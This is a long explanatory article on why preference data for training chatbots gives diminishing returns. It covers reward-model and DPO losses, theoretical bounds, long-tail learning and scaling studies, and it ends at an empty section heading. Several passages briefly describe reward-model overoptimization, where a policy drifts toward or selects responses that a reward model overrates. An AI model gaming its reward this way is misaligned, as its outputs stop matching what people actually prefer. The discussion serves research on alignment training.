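# Diminishing returns in preference data and what the later examples teach

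## Preference data, learning curves and the question about later examples

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same request someone judged better. Companies that build chatbots collect tens of thousands of these records, sometimes millions. They use them late in training, after a language model has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. This stage shapes the length and tone of the chatbot's answers and which requests it refuses.

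Each new batch of preference data usually raises the measured score by less than the one before. A learning curve, which plots performance against the number of training examples, shows this slowdown but not how the later examples changed the model. Anyone deciding when to stop buying data would want to know that. The later examples may have made the model more consistent at things it could already do, or they may have taught it something that comes up once in ten thousand conversations, which would barely change the average score.

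### From a prompt to a label

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA released about 40,000 preference pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which is a good example of how people make them. Each prompt comes from a log of real conversations with chatbots. Two language models from a pool of 17 each write a response. Three to five annotators then independently choose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justify it in a sentence or two.

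The team keeps the three closest scores and discards the pair if those three differ by more than 2. Otherwise, it averages them and rounds the result. Suppose four annotators give −2, −2, −1 and +3. The team drops the +3 as an outlier and rounds the average of the rest, −1.67, to −2, so the first response is preferred. If the average rounds to 0, the pair counts as a tie and isn't used to train the reward model.

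Developers often discard much of this detail before training. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that they have commonly reduced even an eight-point scale to a binary signal, with one response chosen and the other rejected. "Chosen" means only that the response was preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### From the label to an update

To learn from such labels, a training method needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score and only the difference between two scores matters:

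$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

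Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model, a network that assigns these scores. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one, $D$ for the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. Say the reward model scores the winner at 0.2 and the loser at 0.5. It then gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 43%, and the update pushes the two scores toward the right order. The strength of the push is one minus that probability: 0.57 here, but only 0.05 for a pair with a gap of 3 in the right direction.

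The reward model then takes the annotators' place. The language model under training, known as the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, produces responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Without this penalty, the policy could drift toward text that the reward model scores unreliably.

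Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The policy that maximizes the expression above has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for $r$ expresses the score through the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one subtracts two scores. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

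$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the policy implies. The ratio inside it compares the tuned policy's probability of writing a response with the reference model's. The update makes the winning response more likely and the losing one less likely. As in reward modeling, the weight of a pair depends on how badly the model currently ranks it. The tuned policy and the reference model are identical at the start, so every pair has weight one half.

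In both methods, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the model, which is enough to produce diminishing returns from repetitive data. A late pair whose ranking depends on something the model has not learned still gets a large weight.

### Two scores and one axis

Studies of reward models mostly report held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator picked. Guessing earns 50%. Accuracy registers only the order of the two scores, not the gap. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the training pairs of four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, while the predicted probabilities bunched up around one half. (Those percentages flatter the models a little. A fall from 70% to 63% correct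 keeps 90% of the accuracy but loses a third of the advantage over guessing.)

A reward model's accuracy also doesn't determine how good the final chatbot will be. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model as the true standard and tuned policies against the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 when the policy just picked the best of several samples, and 0.61 under full reinforcement learning. They call the relationship weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75, but reward models of similar accuracy did lead to policies of quite different quality.

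The usual score for a policy is its win rate against some opponent:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y_0\sim\pi_0}\; P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$$

The win rate is how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to the opponent $\pi_0$'s, averaged over prompts drawn according to how common they are, $p(x)$. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation of a policy that respects both what judges prefer and how often each prompt occurs. Weighting by frequency is a drawback for studying what later examples teach, because a type of request that makes up one prompt in a thousand can change the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

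How a learning curve looks also depends on the scale of its horizontal axis. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from work on summarization that each doubling of the data added about 1.1% to a reward model's accuracy. At that rate, going from 1,000 pairs to 2,000 gains as much as going from 32,000 to 64,000. On a linear axis the curve rises steeply and then looks flat, while on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, it is a straight line. Returns per pair diminish equally on both, since the later doubling takes 32 times as many pairs to produce the same gain. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, suggest considering logarithmic axes because a linear one can hide small gains that still matter. A curve that seems to plateau on a linear plot may therefore still be rising.

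### Sharpening, or new distinctions

A distinction here is any regularity that decides a whole class of preference pairs, such as a preference for refusing one kind of dangerous request. According to the sharpening account, later examples make a model apply its existing distinctions more strongly or more reliably, while according to the new-distinctions account, they also add new ones.

Sharpening resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge while learning to predict text and that later training mostly draws that knowledge out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the idea measurable by asking how short a program can turn a pretrained model into one that does a task well. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough, about the size of one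 photograph. By contrast, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that performance kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. In mathematics, it found that a handful of examples set the style of the answers, but more examples still improved performance. Most of this dispute concerns training on example answers, so it applies to preference pairs only by analogy.

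Both accounts can be true of the same dataset. Suppose nearly all of its 50,000 pairs reward clear and correct answers, but in forty of them the better answer depends on knowing that two medicines are dangerous together. The last 10,000 ordinary pairs refine what the model has already learned, while the forty may be its only examples of that danger.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretrained models could achieve strong performance, but that eliciting it could take programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced the size of those programs by orders of magnitude. So a model can already contain the fact that two medicines interact without that fact affecting which answer it favors. For preference training, it is sensible to call a distinction new if the model's choices did not depend on it before.

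### What each account predicts

| Observation | If later pairs sharpen | If later pairs add distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Gains shrink | Gains shrink |
| Score on a rare subset | Levels off along with the average | Rises late, when the relevant pairs arrive, while the average hardly moves |
| Deleting pairs | Costs little, whichever late pairs go | Deleting one class of pairs hurts matching test cases and spares the rest |
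| Changes inside the model | Further movement in directions that early pairs established | Additional directions, active on particular prompts |

The average score cannot distinguish between the accounts. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that a learner that simply learns each situation as it occurs will improve along a power law if the environment has a long tail of rare situations. A mixture of components that each improve smoothly, some fast and some slow, produces the same curve, and Novikov considers it practically impossible to tell from the data which mechanism is responsible. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) applies the long-tail idea to language models, treating a smooth curve as the sum of many small, abrupt acquisitions, but acknowledges that one smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

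Scores on rare subsets are more informative, provided someone has separated those subsets out. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) does this by tracking the loss on each example and grouping examples that share learning events, some of which the average loss conceals. With preference data, accuracy on a subset of 50 test pairs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a modest late rise may be noise. Accuracy also counts each pair as either right or wrong, so a steady improvement that moves a score gap from −0.1 to +0.1 makes the pair look suddenly learned. Tracking the gaps themselves would show whether the change was abrupt.

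Deleting examples and retraining comes closest to a controlled experiment. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those that had seen a given picture with those that had not. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, they found 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set) whose classification depended strongly on particular training images, and in 1,298 of these cases on just one. Average accuracy would not reveal the loss of one such training image. The same design can be applied to preference pairs. Researchers can remove a class of pairs, remove an equal number at random for comparison, and check the matching test cases as well as the overall score.

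The boldest claim about changes inside the model comes from *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO. Its internal activations had shifted in nearly the same direction on almost every prompt, and subtracting the average shift nearly restored the old behavior. If this holds in general, DPO mostly moves activations in one direction, and later pairs move them further that way. *MetaSteer* (2026), which develops a more flexible way of steering models, points out that the algebra behind this claim covers only one choice between two next words and does not imply a common direction when the words differ from example to example. A shift that occurs on one prompt in a thousand would also barely show in an average over ordinary prompts, so the search for extra directions has to deliberately include the rare prompts.

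### Three meanings of "more data"

Studies that report the effect of "more data" may have added prompts, response pairs per prompt, or annotators per pair. For example, 12,000 judgments can cover 12,000 pairs with one annotator each or 3,000 pairs with four.

New prompts are the most obvious way to add new situations, if they really differ from the old ones. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example answers and found that more varied prompts and better responses helped, while more examples alone might not.

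Extra response pairs for the same prompt inflate the count fastest. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 training prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs also stops prompts with many responses from dominating it.

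Overlapping pairs still have value. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for a fixed number of annotations, longer rankings generally improved results more than additional prompts did. However, it measured results by average reward score, which favors improvements on common requests.

Additional annotators make the label on an existing pair more reliable, which matters when two labelers agree only about 73% of the time, as with InstructGPT. They don't add new situations, but they can expose disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses datasets with three to five annotators per pair to find cases where people favored opposite responses, some of which may reflect lasting differences between groups rather than mistakes. Wang and colleagues removed pairs with large disagreements from HelpSteer3-Preference, along with potentially unsafe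 prompts and responses. A developer will therefore learn little from the dataset's learning curve about dangerous requests or the questions that divide people most, however many of its 40,000 pairs they train on.

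## Theory: why average gains shrink as comparisons accumulate

Statisticians have long studied how quickly a reward model's scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. How much those comparisons can improve the policy is a separate question. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (January 2026) still listed the effect of data size among the field's open problems.

In September, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula. It has two inputs: the number of comparisons $M$, and the divergence budget $K$, which caps how far the tuned policy may move from the reference model. The policy's gain in true reward grows roughly as

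$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

so the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in experiments that reward rises with the square root of the divergence before it falls. The dependence on $M$ is the new part.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation takes place in a drastically simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from one normal distribution. A prompt admits each response with probability $p$, so at $p = 0.01$ about one response in a hundred is a candidate answer. Someone picks $M$ pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come, and a label on each pair gives the winner. The reference policy chooses blindly among the admissible responses. With the gain $\Delta$ over that policy measured in standard deviations of the reward, every policy that uses the labels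 obeys

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof finds one limit from $K$ and another from $M$, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from $K$ starts with the blind policy. Set the mean reward to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The reward $R$ of a blind choice then satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{tR} \le e^{t^2/2}$ for every positive $t$. A standard inequality restricts how much the average of a quantity $f$ can change when one distribution $Q$ gives way to another distribution $P$:

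$$\mathbb{E}_P f \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\, e^{f}$$

Let $Q$ be the blind policy, $P$ the tuned one, and $f = tR$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}$, which gives $\Delta \le \sqrt{2K}$.

For the limit from $M$, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best a policy can do is to find the highest-reward response that appears in the data and that the prompt admits. Let $Z$ be that reward, or 0 if no such response beats the average. On average the prompt admits at most $2pM$ of the compared responses. Since $e^{tZ}$ is never more than 1 plus the sum of $e^{tR_i}$ over them,

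$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ} \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb{E}Z \le \log \mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ}$, gives $\mathbb{E}Z \le \log(1+2pM)/t + t/2$. Minimizing the right-hand side over $t > 0$ gives $\mathbb{E}Z \le \sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The slow growth comes from the tail of the normal distribution. The best of 10 draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Each new record is harder to beat. At $p = 0.01$ and with a generous divergence budget, the bound works out as follows:

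| Comparisons $M$ | Compared responses that a prompt admits (average, at most) | Upper bound on the gain, in standard deviations | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.26 | |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.90 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4.45 | 0.55 |

The last 900,000 comparisons raise the bound by about a twelfth as much per comparison as the 90,000 before them.

Those figures also require $K$ to be at least 5.3, 7.6 and 9.9 respectively. If a developer fixes $K$ at 5, the bound stops rising at 3.16 after about 7,400 comparisons. A learning curve can therefore flatten completely because training keeps the policy close to the reference model, regardless of what the data contain.

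Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes reasonably close to the upper bound. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair to get a full ranking. The policy then favors the highest-ranked response that the prompt admits. This uses far fewer distinct responses than the upper bound allows for, but because that number enters through a logarithm, the gain is smaller by a factor of only about $\sqrt{2}$ when $M$ is large. Labels with Bradley-Terry noise give the same growth, with a worse constant. At $p = 0.01$ this guarantee applies only from 80,000 comparisons onward, so it doesn't show that any policy can get near the upper bound of 3.26 for 10,000 comparisons.

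### Testing the formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They took 1,000 prompts from a public log of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each, and formed 300 non-overlapping pairs per prompt. They increased the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the large model's labels in a single pass.

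The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each prompt, the small reward model selected the response it scored highest among $N$, and the large model scored that response. Beyond some $N$, the small model increasingly selects responses that it scores too highly, so the team recorded the average gain at the best $N$. A real developer would not know which $N$ that is, so the measured gains are somewhat optimistic.

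The team fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to ten versions of the 0.6-billion model. The fit explained 99.2% of the variation with $f = \sqrt{\log M}$, 99.0% with $\log M$, 80.3% with $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% with $M$. The larger models gave similar results (98.9% and 97.2% for $\sqrt{\log M}$), as did replacing best-of-$N$ selection with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. When random noise flipped a third of the labels, the fits still explained roughly 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller models.

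This is strong evidence against steady growth and against growth with $\sqrt{M}$, but much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm. Those last two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. When rescaled to share their endpoints, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The team's significance test could not separate them for the 0.6-billion model, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. With clean labels, the results for the two larger models favored the square root of the logarithm. Because $a$ and $b$ were free, the experiment tests the shape of the curve and provides little evidence about the sizes in the table above.

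A bigger gap between the proof and the experiment is that the proof lets a policy gain only by choosing responses that appeared in the comparisons, while the experiment tested only new prompts and responses. Taken literally, the independence assumption therefore predicts no gain at all. The reward models did improve, so they had learned something that carries over from one response to another. The parameter $p$ loosely represents that carry-over, but the theory doesn't explain it. Rewards also weren't normally distributed. For all four prompts that the team examined, the tail of low scores was longer than the tail of high ones. The formula seems to describe the curve well, at least for labels from a single model, but it doesn't establish why the curve has that shape.

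### Opposite assumptions, similar curves

The simplified world is still useful as a counterexample. Knowing that one response is good there reveals nothing about the next, so no comparison can strengthen a general tendency. The ceiling rises when new data covers responses that earlier data had not, yet the average gain still flattens. A flat learning curve therefore doesn't show that the later data merely sharpened old distinctions, since the same curve appears where such sharpening is impossible.

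Most theory assumes the opposite. In the linear model that *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) describes as widely used, the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, and every comparison helps to estimate the same weights. Later data can then only sharpen the existing estimates, making them more precise. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a related result for a shared preference function from a known class. If the data cover the relevant responses, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable result is at most a constant divided by the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 lowers this bound ten times as much as going from 100,000 to a million, so this curve also flattens, and does so sooner.

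Real preference data lie between these extremes. Lessons from comparisons carry over to similar cases, as the experiment confirmed, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that comparisons identify only those aspects of a reward that change the difference between two responses. Suppose one weight in a linear model measures whether an answer warns about a drug interaction. If both responses in every pair give the warning, or neither does, the data leave that weight undetermined. The first pairs in which only one response gives the warning add a distinction that the earlier data lacked, even though the model already had a feature for it.

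Both extremes also assume that a consistent true score exists. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when it doesn't, fitting the Bradley-Terry model finds the closest approximation to the real preferences, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. A mistake on a rare kind of pair therefore barely worsens the fit. Collecting ten times as many pairs in the same proportions doesn't change this, because the weights stay the same. The paper also shows that learning is slower where the two responses have similar scores, and where few comparisons link one group of responses to the rest.

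A more capable model doesn't automatically avoid this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) splits a reward model's loss into two parts. A richer internal representation reduces the first part by telling more responses apart, but increases the second by exposing more comparisons that no single score can rank consistently, as happens when groups of annotators disagree.

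### How many examples per value

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024; latest version October 2025) analyzes how much data DPO needs when the preference pairs reflect many different values. The dataset covers $V$ values, such as risk aversion or openness to new ideas. Each value has one cluster of prompts that express it and another of prompts that express its opposite. Each cluster contributes $Q$ training examples, so there are $2VQ$ in all.

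Their analysis follows the reward margin $r_j$ of each example $j$, the gap between the scores that the policy implies for its winning and losing answers. When only the model's last layer changes, the margin grows at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\; a_{ij}\; g(x_i)^{\top} g(x_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and $g(x)$ is the model's internal representation of prompt $x$. The factor $a_{ij}$ is 2 if the two examples have the same winning and losing answers, −2 if the answers are swapped, and 0 if they have no answer in common. One example therefore affects another only if their answers overlap and their prompts have related representations.

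Because each value supplies only a fraction $1/V$ of the examples in this average, margins grow more slowly when there are more values. Im and Li prove that, at an early point in training, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$2VQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

For ten values, they calculate that the bound comes close to zero only with more than 875 examples per cluster. It stays above 100%, where it is uninformative, until about 730 examples per cluster, then falls quickly to around 5% at 880 and 0.4% at 1,000. Moving from 10 values to 100 raises the number of examples per cluster needed for a 5% bound only from about 880 to about 990, because that number grows with the logarithm of $V$. The whole dataset must still grow from around 18,000 examples to around 200,000.

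These thresholds are best read as a general pattern, because the theorem holds only with some probability. In Im and Li's simplified version in the main text, the formula for that probability is negative at 875 examples per cluster and becomes positive only beyond roughly 160,000. The more general statement in their appendix allows for tighter clusters, which would improve the constants.

They also tested the pattern on real models, using statements that express different personas. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement. After they removed what the personas' representations shared, the remainders were nearly perpendicular to one another, as the theory assumes. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. With more personas, the margins grew more slowly over the same number of training steps, whether they trained only the last layer or the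 whole model. Test error rose almost linearly with the number of personas in three different models. That supports the claim about dilution but doesn't establish that the required number of examples per value grows logarithmically.

A later batch's coverage affects what the model learns more than its size does. A thousand pairs about a value missing from the earlier data could take the model from guessing to near-perfect accuracy on that value, which a thousand pairs about familiar values could not do. If there are 100 equally common values, though, this would raise average accuracy by only half a percentage point.

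Im and Li assume equally common values, answers of a single token (a word or piece of a word), correct labels, and test prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Ordinary preference data violate several of these assumptions. Their extension to longer answers describes how the margins change but offers no comparable guarantee. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* allows wrong labels and describes how performance decays as they become more common. For the present question, the assumption of equal frequency is the most serious problem because it rules out rare cases.

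### The long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare. The learner doesn't know the frequencies beforehand and may not be able to label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.

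In a dataset of $n$ examples, the interesting subpopulations are those with a frequency of about $1/n$. Each has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. If one appears exactly once, the learner can't know whether it is an oddity that will never come up again or a type that makes up $1/n$ of all future cases. Ignoring it is therefore a gamble. The main theorem puts a price on this:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[u]$$

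where $u$ counts the examples that are the only one of their type and that the trained model still gets wrong. The factor $\lambda$ is the average frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 types, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common type is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and each one that the model fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about $0.47/n$. Each loss is tiny, but a model that fits none of these examples loses about 7 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang later found real cases of this kind in an ImageNet experiment.

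In this theory, the learner still learns something new from later data. With 10,000 examples, it is learning types that make up one case in 10,000. With a million, it is learning types a hundred times rarer. The return per example falls because learning a rarer type raises the average less.

Applying this to preference pairs takes care, because the proof assumes that examples of one type share the same correct label and that the rest of the data often don't reveal it. A pretrained language model already knows a great deal before preference training, so it may handle many unseen types correctly. Preference labels are also noisier than the labels in most image collections. Feldman allows for wrong labels as long as the observed label is still the most likely to be right, but fitting a lone example helps less as its label becomes less reliable. Finally, a short training run with a penalty for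 moving away from the reference model gives little opportunity to memorize single examples, so preference training may be poor at using them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine rare things they have memorized, which would make each one worth more than its own frequency suggests.

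*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* replaces the single example with a threshold. A model learns a skill once the training set contains $\tau$ examples that use it. If a share $p$ of the examples use the skill, that happens when the dataset reaches a size $D$ with

$$D \cdot p = \tau$$

so common skills come first. Suppose the share of the $k$-th most common skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The number of skills learned then grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the part of the loss that more data can remove shrinks as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times the data teach the model about five times as many skills, while that part of the loss only halves.

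One test of this used an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to 5 million, networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, however, the loss on most words improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which fits the theory only if several skills contribute to predicting each word.

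The order in which a model learns skills doesn't always follow their frequency, either. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the link between how common a skill is and how soon a network learns it depends on the training algorithm. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival explanations in which some skills are prerequisites for others. For DPO, Im and Li found in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* that the model learns a preference faster when its internal representations separate the two sides clearly. A model could therefore learn a rare preference with an obvious cue before a common but subtle one.

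### Three distinctions in one dataset

The threshold rule shows what an average score can miss. Suppose three distinctions decide 50%, 1% and 0.01% of preference pairs, and the model needs 50 relevant examples to learn each one. On prompts where a distinction matters, the policy wins half the time before learning it and every time afterward. Each kind of prompt is as common in the test as in the training data.

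| Share of pairs that the distinction decides | Pairs collected when the model learns it | Gain in overall win rate | Relevant prompts in a test of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 points | 500 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 10 |
| 0.01% | 500,000 | 0.005 points | 0.1 |

A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The developer would see a large jump within the first 100 pairs and then, most likely, only noise. The gain at 5,000 pairs is a third of the standard error, and the gain at 500,000 is one three-hundredth of it. A test would need around 300 million prompts for the gain at 500,000 pairs to be twice the standard error. Most tests of 1,000 prompts wouldn't include any prompt to which the rarest distinction applies.

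By contrast, on a test of 100 prompts chosen because they involve the rarest distinction, the win rate would rise from about 50% to 100%, a gain much larger than the initial standard error of 5 points. Similarly, 50 training pairs collected to show this distinction would be as useful for learning it as 500,000 ordinary pairs.

The numbers depend on the assumption that the three distinctions are separate and equally hard to learn, which may not hold for real preference data. A model that has already learned the relevant facts might need only a handful of examples for the rarest case, while a subtle distinction might take thousands. The model might also handle the rare case early by generalizing from a common distinction, such as a general preference for caution in medical answers. Later pairs would then add little about the rare case, and the overall win rate would look the same.

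## Reward models: accuracy as the number of comparisons grows

### The early curves

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained seven reward models to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and the training sets held between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. The estimate mentioned earlier, that each doubling of the data adds about 1.1 points of held-out accuracy, comes from this study. Eight times as many comparisons therefore raised accuracy by a little over 3 points. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points and needed no extra labels.

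Two years later a team at Anthropic measured the same thing for conversations. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model and pick the more helpful of two responses at every turn. Each reward model saw each pair only once, so its accuracy over the course of training doubles as a curve of accuracy against data. For the helpfulness comparisons, the team fitted

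$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8\cdot 10^4}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. The base of the logarithm matters here, and the formula doesn't specify it. Elsewhere in the paper the team writes log 64 ≈ 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. One doubling of $D$ then adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.04 points (in base 10 it would be only 0.45). That is very close to the result for summaries.

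For a model with 52 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.5%. Reaching 80% would take about 22 million comparisons, and reaching 90% about 18 billion. The fit can't really hold that far out, but it shows how quickly the data requirement grows when each doubling adds about one percentage point.

The curves became less regular when the team mixed in red-team data. For this data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of two, which became the rejected response in training. A model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because a detailed, obliging answer usually wins in a helpfulness pair but often loses in a red-team pair. Average accuracy on the mixture therefore depends on how well the model has learned when to prefer such an answer. Curves can also be irregular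 when the data is all of one kind. When the Anthropic team trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, models with a few hundred million parameters behaved quite differently from models with a few billion.

Both studies cover the middle of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) covers its beginning, using labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models trained on these labels hardly did better than guessing, whatever their size. With more, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to start improving, although the team adds that this contradicts some of its other internal findings and may be an artifact of the setup.

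They also checked whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better result than one, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. This counts against a crude version of sharpening, in which later pairs help only by pushing the model further in a direction set by earlier pairs, because repeating the earlier pairs should do that too. It leaves open a subtler version, in which later pairs help by correcting the model's estimate of how much an old distinction matters, which only fresh pairs can do.

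Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is at the high end of the range, with a total of 2.9 million comparisons according to Shen and colleagues. It tracked reward model accuracy as new batches arrived each week. Accuracy was still rising, and Meta concluded that its reward models had not yet saturated. But the weekly batches can differ in more than size, so this curve can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of different kinds of comparisons.

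### Four datasets, four curves

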